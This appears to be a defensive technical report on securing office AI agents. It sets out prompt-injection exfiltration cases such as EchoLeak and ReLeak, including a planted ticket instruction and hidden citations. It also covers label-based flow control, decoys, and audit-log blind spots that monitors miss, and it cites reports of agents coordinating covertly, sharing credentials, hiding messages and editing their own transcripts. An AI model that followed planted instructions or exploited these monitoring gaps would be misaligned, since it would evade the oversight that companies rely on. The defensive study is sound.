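Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw it named EchoLeak, which let a single email from outside make Copilot leak data. Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the flaw exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever it had retrieved from the mailbox, file stores and Teams chats. The victim did not have to click on anything, and as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting would have helped. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions missed the researchers' email, which read like instructions to a colleague.

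Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia gives no findings from customers' logs. But the researchers could make Copilot omit the malicious email from the sources it cited, so an employee who checked those sources would have found nothing wrong.

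The same team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more leaks in Copilot on 3 December 2026. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. The user again did not have to open the attacker's email, but the attack worked only once the user asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists work emails, chats and files as the data at risk, and reports that a documented block on outgoing traffic failed. Microsoft fixed the leaks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

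Atlassian's assistant Rovo has had similar problems. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Atlassian fixed a flaw that let one crafted link make Rovo leak company data. In a separate test, described in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, Jira tickets and internal documents appeared in the log of the server used as the attacker's. That log is clear evidence of a leak, but the victim of a real attack would not have access to it.

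The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring. A company would have trouble noticing a leak in which its own assistant read files it was allowed to read, and Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing prompt injection tools aimed at agents. Fixes also tend to block only one attack route at a time. In July 2026, four research teams broke different agents within ten days, and Constantin (2026) traces all four attacks to the same underlying flaw in *AI agent security*. Training models to resist planted instructions has not solved the problem either. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

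### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control uses a program outside the language model to track where data came from and who may read it, so it doesn't have to judge whether a text is malicious. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers, and an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source. *SPA* (2026) traces the two kinds of label to Bell–LaPadula and Biba, classic models of computer security.

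Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the basic method assumes that all of them did. If an output z draws on documents x and y, its permitted readers R are the people who may read both:

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The output is trusted only if both documents are. Before a tool call runs, the program can apply two rules. One allows actions with real consequences, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted has influenced them. The other allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

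Neither rule depends on the wording, because a summary, translation or coded reference to a document has the same label as the document itself. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses this to improve a content filter. The filter gets the full set of records that may have influenced an agent's message, so it can look for paraphrases and partial leaks that it might miss if it saw only the outgoing text.

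### One document, from reading to an attempted email

Suppose Ana asks an agent to summarise a confidential sales forecast and a supplier's ticket, then email the summary to her colleague Ben. Only Ana and Ben may read the forecast. Ana's request is trusted and contains nothing secret, so the session starts without restrictions.

The agent opens the forecast, and the document store returns it with the label "trusted, Ana and Ben". From then on, only Ana and Ben may read anything the model writes in this session. Next the agent opens the ticket. Anyone may read it, but an outsider wrote it, so its label is "untrusted, everyone". The session's label becomes "untrusted, Ana and Ben".

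The ticket contains a planted instruction to send the forecast to an outside address. The model follows it and issues a call to email a two-sentence paraphrase of the forecast. Before the email tool runs, the program checks the recipient against the label. The outside address is not a permitted reader, and the session is untrusted, so the program blocks the call and can alert Ana or a security team.

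If the company enforces both rules, it blocks Ana's legitimate request to email Ben a summary. Ben may read the forecast, so the email passes the rule on readers, but it fails the rule on trust. FIDES can avoid this by keeping the ticket's text away from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary, and the main model passes it on without reading it. The company can then require trust only for the decision to send the email and the choice of recipient. The ticket's text might still distort the summary, but it can no longer affect who receives it.

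*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a similar case in which an agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document and email the summary. When the only protection was a prompt telling the agent not to leak data, it sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. It never leaked the plans under any of the three sets of label rules tested, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

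### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Larger tests mostly use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. The last result is partly due to how they labeled the data, because they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to label its fields without knowing which ones attackers will use.

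This protection reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. The ordinary agent finished 75% of the office tasks and 93% of the Slack tasks, while FIDES with its rules on finished 59% and 48%. Some of the loss was intentional, because several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

*Formal Policy Enforcement* compared several defences on the same benchmark and model:

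| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 56.9% | 25.2% |
| Only the tools the request seems to need | 72.4% | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| FIDES label rules | 32.2% | 31.0% | 1.5% |
| Provenance rules | 57.3% | 49.4% | 1.7% |

The provenance rules check whether the user asked for an action and where its details, such as the recipient's address, came from. An agent can therefore keep working after reading an outsider's text. The researchers who proposed these rules also built the version of FIDES they compared them with. That version completed fewer tasks than FIDES did in Costa and colleagues' tests, so its 32% figure may overstate how much labels reduce task completion. Limiting the agent's tools appears to offer the best trade-off in the table, but it doesn't guarantee protection, because an attacker can still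 use the email tool when the task requires it.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and better models seem to lose fewer completed tasks. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a layer that checks permissions instead of labels. The layer lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points when the researchers simulated a person approving some of the blocked actions.

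*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons undervalue labels. Companies often make an agent ask a person before it does anything important, but benchmarks let the undefended agent act as though someone had approved everything. With labels, the agent needs to ask only when an action would break a rule. The paper's system also lets a person vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the person approves the email once instead of answering ten requests. The system completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. However, the person has to read each email carefully before vouching for it, because doing so also clears any planted instruction they miss.

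### Permitted actions and spreading restrictions

An agent can leak information through an action that every rule allows. After reading the forecast, Ana's agent might send a customer a public brochure either today or tomorrow. The email passes because the brochure contains no secrets, but the agent could choose the day based on the forecast. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES controls the data an agent puts into its tool calls, but not what an observer can infer from the choice or order of those calls. They also state that their model doesn't cover timing. Preventing such leaks would mean banning almost any publicly visible action once an agent has read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that leaks through such choices can be efficient, and by Schroeder de Witt's argument even one bit may be enough to do harm.

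These systems can miss covert coordination because they are designed to treat the model as trustworthy and the outsider as the threat. The system by Kolluri and colleagues lets data leave if the agent has read nothing untrusted or if the recipients are permitted to read the data. An agent that has read nothing untrusted may therefore send a confidential file to anyone, on the assumption that its user wanted this. An agent that decided by itself to share the file would pass the same check. To guard against that, a company would have to check recipients' permissions on every write, including writes to shared tickets and calendars.

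Labels also don't block a data flow unless a rule forbids it. OpenAI's agents swapped ideas and answers on a server they could all use, and labels would have blocked this only if the company had marked each task's data as off limits to agents working on other tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement* describes rules of roughly this kind for OpenClaw, a personal assistant framework in which agents share a memory. The rules stop information from passing from one person's agent to another's through that memory.

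Strict labels can make an agent useless in another way, because the list of people allowed to read its output can only shrink as it reads more data. If Ana's agent reads the forecast and then a hiring plan meant for Ana and Carla, only Ana may read what it writes afterwards, even a lunch invitation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. The paper suggests labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source. FIDES can also show the main model only a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email, such as whether it asks for a meeting, which limits the outsider's influence to one bit. Without measures like these, employees may get so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

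### Decoy records

A company can also plant records that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, which security researchers call honeytokens. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists four traditional kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) explains that any contact with a honeytoken normally raises an alert. With office agents, this would probably cause many false alarms, because an assistant that searches a whole file store may open a decoy innocently. A decoy that turns up somewhere else is more suspicious.

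*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) puts fake credentials in the text that the model sees and keeps the real ones in the software that runs its tools. The model has no reason to repeat a fake credential, so a simple text search of its answers can reveal a leak. The design does not cover credentials that the model writes into tool calls, which an agent uses to edit a calendar or ticket. A company would have to search those calls as well, and an agent could still defeat the search by disguising the credential. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes a related weakness in decoy files that contact their owner when somebody opens them outside the company. These files often fail with language models because the services that feed documents to a model tend to strip out the part that contacts the owner.

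A decoy login raises an alert when somebody tries to use it, even if it was perfectly hidden in the message that carried it. OpenAI's agents passed each other credentials on their message board, so a few decoy logins might have given the company a warning that was harder to dismiss than a port sweep.

Evidence on how well decoys work against AI agents is still limited. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare a system with decoys to an equally hardened system without them, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that attacking agents can recognise decoy systems and avoid them. Decoys also protect large collections better than single facts. If 1% of a customer database is fake, an agent that leaks 300 records at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one decoy (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The chance falls to about 10% if the agent leaks ten records, and to zero if it picks out a single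 real customer.

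## What activity logs record and what anomaly detection finds in them

A decoy record only catches an agent that uses it. To find agents that never touch anything forbidden, a company can look for unusual behaviour in the activity logs of the services they use. The search can find only what the services record, and it produces many false alerts because office agents often do unusual things for legitimate reasons.

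### What an entry contains

When an agent edits a planning document in SharePoint, the file store of Microsoft 365, the audit record can include the account, the operation, the document's full URL, the time, the service and an IP address, according to Microsoft's list of audit properties. The list has no field for the text the agent wrote, although mailbox records can include a message's subject line and records of administrators' actions can include a setting's old and new values. The IP address can mislead, because it sometimes belongs to an application acting for the user, such as Office on the web.

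Microsoft keeps more detailed records for its assistant, Copilot. For each answer, it logs the files, emails and other items that Copilot used, their sensitivity labels, and whether Copilot read, created or modified them. It also logs the agent's name and version, details of the model, and a flag for any item in which Microsoft detected planted instructions. The log identifies the user's prompts and Copilot's responses by number but doesn't include their text. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, the log likewise identifies the conversation by number, and Microsoft offers a separate product that tries to retrieve the text.

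Google has been adding similar records. It announced a log event for each time its assistant Gemini reads a Gmail message on a user's behalf (Google, 2025). In Drive, Google logs Gemini reading file content only when this happens outside the file the user has open in the web version. Drive also logs searches with their search terms. If an agent searched for another agent's notes, those terms could help an investigator work out what it was looking for.

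GitHub's audit log entries include the account, action, repository, country and time. For actions outside the website, they also include how the account signed in. GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* explains that owners can filter the entries by these properties but can't search them by text.

### Actions that leave no entry

By default, Microsoft 365 logs a new calendar event if a delegate or administrator creates it, but not if the mailbox's owner does. Delegates have permission to use someone else's mailbox, and the administrator category includes applications that impersonate a user. An agent with its own mailbox is the owner, so giving each agent its own account, which is otherwise good practice, can remove a record that the company would have had if the agent had worked as a delegate. The company can turn on logging of these events for a mailbox, but Microsoft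 then stops updating that mailbox's list of logged owner actions, and the company has to maintain the list itself.

GitHub has a similar gap for tickets, which it calls issues. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists events for editing, deleting and pinning a comment, but none for posting one. Anyone who opens the ticket can see the comment, but a monitor that relies on the audit log alone would miss it. GitHub can also notify a company's server when something happens in a repository, and it recommends these notifications over the log for some purposes.

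Unlogged reads are a bigger problem for detecting coordination, because a message has no effect until another agent reads it. Google's calendar log mainly covers changes. Microsoft logs access to mail by default, but it logs when someone opens a mailbox folder only if an administrator turns this on. Even then, it merges a delegate's visits to a folder into one record every 24 hours. An agent that opened a colleague's calendar folder every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would leave the same single record as an agent that opened it once.

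Services also delete old entries. Microsoft keeps mailbox audit records for 90 days by default. GitHub's audit log covers 180 days, but it keeps Git events, such as uploads of new commits, for only seven days. Exports of Git events omit any that started in a web browser or through GitHub's main programming interfaces. If a monitor needed 200 mailbox records from an agent that produces ten a week, collecting them would take 20 weeks, so the company would have to copy the records elsewhere before Microsoft deleted them.

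### When the log is wrong

An action that a service is supposed to log may leave no entry. In July 2025 a researcher at the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file with no log entry showing that it had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that users could cause this deliberately, though the researcher first found it by accident while testing a product that needed the log entries. Another researcher had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, but reportedly chose not to notify customers. Companies that used Copilot before then may have incomplete logs without knowing it.

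Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports another gap. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, four kinds of administrative changes to agents left no log entry, including removing an agent's sign-in requirement and turning off detailed logging of its conversations. Datadog found all four logged correctly when it retested them in October, but by November logging of two had become unreliable again. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault.

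Datadog's researchers changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours for slow entries to arrive, and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events. A company could do the same with a test agent and the actions it cares about most. It would have to repeat the test regularly, since a single test in October would have given a misleadingly good result. An anomaly detector can't make up for missing entries, because it can't distinguish an agent whose actions went unrecorded from one that did nothing.

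### Which agent acted, and on which task

Microsoft's audit records now have a user type for AI agents, with an identifier for the "primary agent". If that agent hands work to other agents, the others may not appear under their own identities. Some SharePoint records list the account as "app@sharepoint", which means an application with broad permissions acted on behalf of a user, an administrator or a service. An investigator would need other records to find out who or what made the request.

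Google is also partway through adding agent identities. *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (Google, 2026) announced identities and auditing in August for agents built in Workspace Studio, Google's tool for automating office work without programming. Google calls these automations "flows" and logs both that a flow acted and whose authority it used, even if colleagues see only the owner's name. In the calendar log, the field for the agent's product supports only flows so far, though Google plans to add other agents. The field for user approval is either "True" or blank, so a blank could mean that nobody approved the action or that it didn't need approval.

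GitHub's records come closest to connecting an action with its purpose, because GitHub attaches a session number to an agent's action, and a reviewer can use that number to find the task. But the entry doesn't list the tickets or files the task required, so a program that reads only the log can't determine whether the agent had a reason to open a particular one.

Shared accounts cause a more basic problem. If two agents use the same account and one reads a note the other wrote, the log shows one account reading its own note, just as it would if a single agent were keeping notes for itself. The agents in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment believed they were using their own workspace, and if all four had shared one account, the log would also have shown a single account using its own workspace.

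An activity log may name the right application without revealing that someone other than its owner is directing it. In April 2026, a break-in at the web-hosting company Vercel began with a compromised AI tool from another company. Attackers used the tool's approved access to Google Workspace to reach Vercel's production systems, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex ITDR* (2026).

### From entries to alerts

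Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, says its product looks for attackers who misuse Google Workspace's own legitimate features. The product learns each account's usual behaviour, such as how many files it opens per hour, when it is active, which applications it authorises and where it connects from. It raises an alert when the account departs from that behaviour, and groups alerts that involve the same account, occur close together and resemble a known attack.

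The same steps would work for agents. Suppose an invoicing agent opened an average of 40 documents per session over the past month, where a session is one run on one task. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around the average, was 8. Today the agent opened 72. A simple detector would calculate

z = (x − μ)/σ = (72 − 40)/8 = 4

where x is today's count, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. Four standard deviations would be extremely rare if the counts followed a bell curve, but office work doesn't. If the company closes its accounts at the end of each month, the agent may open 70 documents every time, and the detector will raise the same false alert every month unless it compares month-ends with other month-ends.

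A baseline also requires a history of the agent's behaviour. Many agents exist for one task and then disappear, so a company may have to compare them with earlier agents in the same role. A new model can change the habits of every agent at once. The version and model details in Copilot's records would help, because a detector could start a new baseline when they change instead of flagging every agent. Worse, a baseline may include the behaviour that the company wants to find. A detector trained on activity from OpenAI's package server in June 2026 would have treated the notes that agents left there as normal.

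A detector would also need to group alerts by the document or ticket that both agents used, as well as by account. An attacker's actions may all appear under one stolen account, but in covert coordination one agent writes and another reads, and neither may look very odd alone. Grouping only by account would separate the two agents' alerts.

Palo Alto Networks reproduced the stages of a realistic attack in a laboratory, but it gives no detection rate or false positive rate for its product. It concedes that agents have made such attacks harder to find, because their constant reading of mail and files hides an attacker's similar activity. Of the 23 alerts it lists for Google Workspace, two concern unusual volumes of file activity, most of the others concern changes to settings, permissions or sign-in security, and none detects one account reading what another wrote.

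### Regular timing

One way to find an agent that keeps checking a record for replies is to divide the standard deviation of the gaps between its visits by the average gap. Gaps of 300, 302, 299, 301 and 298 seconds average 300 and give a ratio of about 0.005, which suggests a timer. Gaps of 20, 400, 65, 900 and 115 seconds have the same average but give a ratio of about 1.1, which is more typical of someone working through varied tasks.

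The test would also flag every agent that runs on a schedule. If a company has one agent that copies meetings between calendars every hour and another that looks for new tickets every five minutes, both would score as more regular than any person. But an agent that checks for messages between other steps may not look regular, because the time its model takes to reason varies from step to step.

The delay between one agent's write and another's read may be more informative. If a second agent repeatedly opens a document within a minute of the first agent's edits, at any time of day, it is probably responding to them. Approved workflows produce the same pattern, though, because companies often set one agent to start as soon as another finishes. Measuring the delay also requires a timestamp for each read, which a merged daily record doesn't provide.

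### Rare combinations of application and object

Agents might also leave messages in places that have nothing to do with their work. A detector can score each combination of an application and an object by how rare it has been:

s = log₂(1/p)

Here p is the share of the application's past actions that involved the object. If half of the invoicing agent's edits were in the invoices folder, another edit there scores 1. If four of its 4,096 edits were in the recruitment team's calendar, another edit there scores 10. For an object the agent has never used, p would be zero and the score infinite, so a detector has to assume a small starting value for p.

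This should catch an agent that starts writing in a record its task gives it no reason to use. It would be unlikely to catch two agents that exchange messages in a ticket they both update every day, since it is common for those agents to edit that ticket.

New work produces rare combinations all the time. If a company has 200 agents and each opens five documents a day that it has never opened before, that makes 1,000 new combinations a day. Scoring whole folders or projects instead of single documents would reduce the number, but the detector would then miss one strange ticket in a familiar project. The detector could also compare an agent with others in the same role, so that only the first invoicing agent to open a new supplier's file raises an alert.

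### Which agent reads what another wrote

A monitor can combine records of writes and reads into a graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another whenever the second reads something the first wrote. Arrows in both directions between two agents with unrelated tasks would deserve a closer look, especially if they recur. The graph doesn't depend on the wording of messages, so it could reveal an exchange even if the text looked normal.

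Approved cooperation produces many arrows in the graph. If the 16 Claude agents that wrote a compiler all read each other's changes, that one project would produce 16 × 15 = 240 arrows. An agent that maintains a staff handbook would have an arrow to every agent that reads the handbook. A detector can give popular documents less weight by using the same formula as before, with p as the share of agents that open the document. A handbook that 90% of agents open then counts for about 0.15, and a note that one agent in 200 opens counts for about 7.6.

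Discounting popular documents would make a large message board harder to detect, because each visit would count less as more agents joined. The board on OpenAI's package server, for example, had about 1,200 participants. Comparing arrows with the agents' assigned tasks avoids this problem, because a popular board is still unexpected if its readers were supposed to work alone.

The logs also introduce errors into the graph. If five agents have edited a document and a sixth opens it, the log doesn't show whose text the sixth agent read, so the monitor must either draw an arrow from all five or pick among them without evidence. Google Drive sometimes retrieves files before a user asks for them and records this as a separate event, "Item content prefetched". A monitor that counted these events as reads would draw arrows for text that nobody had used. And if one agent hides a message in a ticket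 that another agent was assigned to read, the graph shows only an expected arrow.

### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and 10 of them involve covert coordination. A detector finds 90% of the covert sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, error rates that would be respectable in many tests. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are true. If each alert takes an analyst ten minutes to review, the company needs about 21 analysts working eight-hour days to review them all.

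For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector could raise only 9 false alerts among 99,990 innocent sessions, a false positive rate of about 0.009%.

| False positive rate | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The table is optimistic because it keeps the detection rate at 90%, although a higher threshold for alerts would lower that rate too.

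It's also hard to confirm that a detector is this accurate. The company would have to test it on about 33,000 innocent sessions, without a single false alert, to be 95% confident that the true false-alert rate was below 0.009%. Those sessions would have to resemble the company's own work, including month-ends and new projects. Measuring the detection rate is harder still, because a company may have no confirmed cases of covert coordination to test with.

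Combining detectors helps if they make different errors. Suppose the company investigates only sessions that two detectors flag, each with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, both flag about 8 covert sessions and 10 innocent ones, so nearly half the alerts are true. But the same event often causes false alerts in both. A new project, for example, changes the timing of an agent's work and also makes it open unfamiliar documents. If the second detector also flags half of the first's false alerts, about 500 false alerts remain and only 1.6% of all alerts are true.

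### What separate identities and recorded tasks change

A shared account makes one agent's unusual activity harder to detect, just as it weakened the evidence from ticket comments. Suppose ten agents each open a number of documents per day that varies with a standard deviation of 10, and one agent opens 40 more than usual. That is four standard deviations above normal if the agent has its own account, but only about 1.3 if all ten share an account and work independently. The monitor also needs separate accounts to draw arrows between the agents.

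Recorded tasks help in a different way, by letting the monitor start with a smaller group of sessions. Suppose the company records which agents it has assigned to which project, and finds that in 2,000 of the 100,000 daily sessions an agent read something written by an agent on an unrelated project. If this group includes 8 of the 10 covert sessions, its base rate is 0.4% instead of 0.01%. The same detector now raises about 7 true alerts and 20 false ones, so roughly a quarter are true. For half to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.36%, which is 40 times the 0.009% required when monitoring all sessions.

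These figures depend on the detector working as well in the smaller group as it did overall, and it may not. Sessions that cross project boundaries are more likely to look odd for innocent reasons, such as an agent searching the whole file store for an answer. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent sessions in this group, it would raise about 200 false alerts, and 3.5% of all alerts would be true. The company would also miss the two covert sessions outside the group, where agents coordinated within a shared project or without reading each other's records.

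The records must also be accurate. If agents can create helpers or hand over parts of a job, the software that starts the new agent has to record the assignment at that moment. Otherwise, each legitimate handover looks like contact between unrelated agents. The agents shouldn't be able to edit the record. Some of OpenAI's agents altered parts of their own transcripts, and an agent that could add itself to a project could make any exchange look approved.

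## Checking and rewriting text to find or remove hidden messages

Two agents on the same project could exchange hidden messages in a ticket that both have to edit, and the activity log would show nothing unusual. To find such a message, a monitor has to examine the ticket's text. A company can also reword the text before the other agent reads it, which may destroy a message that no monitor has noticed.

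### Searching for known markers

The simplest check searches a text for features that ordinary writing rarely needs, such as invisible characters. The monitor must know in advance which features to look for, but it needs no examples and no language model. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested this on 160 answers from small language models. They copied each answer and used invisible characters to hide a short message in the copy. Their scanner flagged all 160 copies and none of the originals.

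A search like this can't find anything outside its list, which is why Tailor and colleagues' first checks missed many of Gemini's messages.

### Training a classifier on examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples to separate innocent texts from texts with hidden messages. Training usually requires thousands of examples, which should resemble the texts and hiding methods that the monitor will have to check. A company probably has no confirmed examples of hidden messages from its own agents, so it would have to create artificial ones.

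*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 text detectors. Researchers had tested 46 of them on tweets, 43 on film reviews and 31 on news articles, all from collections dating from 2017 or earlier. In the usual test, people wrote the innocent texts and a language model generated the ones with hidden messages. A detector can then score well just by distinguishing human from machine writing, which wouldn't help in an office where agents write all the ticket comments.

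Classifiers also lose accuracy on kinds of text they weren't trained on. *REED* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on 20,000 texts from one of these three collections and tested them on another. Half of the test texts contained hidden messages, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Two existing detectors averaged between 53% and 75%, depending on the hiding method. A correction that adjusts how the detector represents the new texts raised this range to between 66% and 75%. If a detector with 75% accuracy misses hidden messages and raises false alarms at the same rate, it flags one in four texts that contain no message.

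Hidden messages are also rare in practice, which makes training harder. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FADRW*, trained classifiers on conversations from Reddit, X and Weibo in which fewer than 1% of the posts contained messages. They reported the F1 score, which falls with both missed messages and false alerts:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of messages found, FP the number of false alerts and FN the number of messages missed. A classifier that finds 80 of 100 messages and raises 20 false alerts scores 160/200, or 80%. Liu and colleagues' own method scored between 12% and 90% on Reddit and between 19% and 77% on Weibo, depending on how the messages were hidden. Messages were often harder to find in texts with more hidden information per word, which is odd if the classifier was detecting the messages themselves. It may have been responding partly to how machine-like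 the text was.

These text experiments all trained and tested their classifiers on the same hiding methods, so they did not measure performance on unseen ones. Research on images gives some indication of what to expect. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) reports that a classical detector was more than 99% accurate on every hiding method tested except one, where it reached 80%. But in *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026), leading detectors did no better than guessing when the test images came from a different dataset. The paper's own detector stayed at least 76.55% accurate across hiding methods built on different kinds of neural network, so some of what a detector learns can carry over between methods.

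### Asking a language model to judge

A company can also ask a language model whether a text seems to contain a hidden message. The model can work with few or no labelled examples, but to judge what is normal it needs the agent's task and related records as well as the text. For example, a mention of the Lisbon office may be strange in a ticket about a broken printer in Oslo but ordinary in one about travel expenses. Unlike most classifiers, the model can give a reason that an analyst can check.

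There is little evidence on how well checking text for hidden messages works. Yan and colleagues list only five detectors suited to large language models, including a 2024 method in which ChatGPT classifies a sentence after seeing up to 32 labelled examples. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) trained language models further for this task and reported that they beat existing detectors, even on datasets not used in training. However, the models relied on how fluent and sensible a text was, and short, fluent texts were the most likely to escape detection. Agents now write more fluently than 2024 models did, so this clue is probably weaker.

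The choice of judge also matters, since Claude could read almost none of Gemini's hidden messages in Tailor and colleagues' tests. The suspected agent could also include instructions to the judge in the text it writes, as in prompt injection. An alert is a reason for a person to look at the record, and a clean verdict is weak evidence that the text contains no hidden message.

### Comparing text with what a model would have written

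An agent that hides a message in its wording sometimes has to choose a word it would not otherwise have chosen. A monitor can look for this by running a reference model over the text and calculating how surprising the words are on average:

s = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to word i, given the text before it. Real models work with pieces of words, but the calculation is the same. Suppose the five words of a short comment have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/2. Their surprise values are 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 bits, an average of 1.6. If hiding a message leads the agent to choose words with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2, 1/16 and 1/4 instead, the average rises to 2.4. A single comment is weak evidence, but an agent whose comments average 2.4 bits when its model normally averages 1.6 deserves a closer look.

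For an exact comparison, the monitor needs the agent's model, its settings and everything the agent had read before it wrote. A company that rents its agents may have only the documents, so it would have to use a different model as a rough reference. Dimgba and Williams did this with two small models. They trained a classifier on 17 measurements, most of them based on these models' probabilities, and tested it on topics that were not in its training data. The AUROC was 0.986 for messages spread over nearly every word of an answer but only 0.725 for messages hidden in a few choices between synonyms. The synonym messages were just one to four bits long, so there was far less to detect.

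A classifier that used only measurements of how likely the text was reached an AUROC of 0.891 across all the messages, and adding the other text measurements raised it only to 0.897. But comparing probabilities doesn't help if the hidden message leaves them exactly as they were. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), trained classifiers were right about half the time on texts designed to leave the probabilities unchanged, and three human readers also struggled.

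### How much a reference helps

*When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* (Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang, ICML 2026) measured how much it matters what the monitor can see. The study considered agents that send each other images and share an image encoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers. One agent could hide information in those numbers while barely changing the picture, and the receiver recovered more than 97% of the hidden bits. The researchers built this channel themselves, so the study does not show that agents would start using one unprompted.

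*When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* tested seven detectors with four levels of access. Detectors that saw only the pixels reached an AUROC of 0.61, not far above guessing, while those that could also compare the image with a reference reached 1.00.

Some office work provides such a reference. If an agent copies a chart from a report into a presentation, the company can compare the copy with the original. If it corrects the spelling in a contract, a reviewer can use the previous version to see exactly which words changed and check whether each change was a correction. A new ticket comment has no original. Running the same model again with the same prompt would normally produce different wording, because models choose their words partly at random, so the monitor can compare only probabilities. The perfect score is therefore most relevant to copied or lightly edited material, and even there the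 result comes from images.

Ge-Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting a detector's errors at a working threshold, because the AUROC alone can hide serious weaknesses. For example, Dimgba and Williams's detector had an overall AUROC of 0.904 with the invisible-character scanner included. But at a threshold that flagged one of 104 clean answers, it flagged only one of the 104 answers with synonym messages.

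### Rewriting text without finding the message

A company can alter every text its agents produce, whether or not it looks suspicious. Normalising puts a text into a standard form, for example by removing invisible characters and extra spaces. Paraphrasing goes further by having a language model restate the content in its own words. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) includes a prompt instructing such a model to keep every fact and shade of meaning, including the "roughly" in "roughly 37%", but to choose its own vocabulary, sentence breaks and paragraph breaks. Neither method depends on detecting a hidden message, but the designer has to decide in advance which features of a text carry meaning.

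In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing against models that hide information in their written reasoning. According to Dimgba and Williams, it greatly limited how much hidden information got through. A year later, *Hidden in Plain Text*, by Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, examined whether hidden messages can arise without instructions and how well existing defences cope. Dimgba and Williams describe the results as less reassuring, because neither oversight nor paraphrasing consistently prevented the communication.

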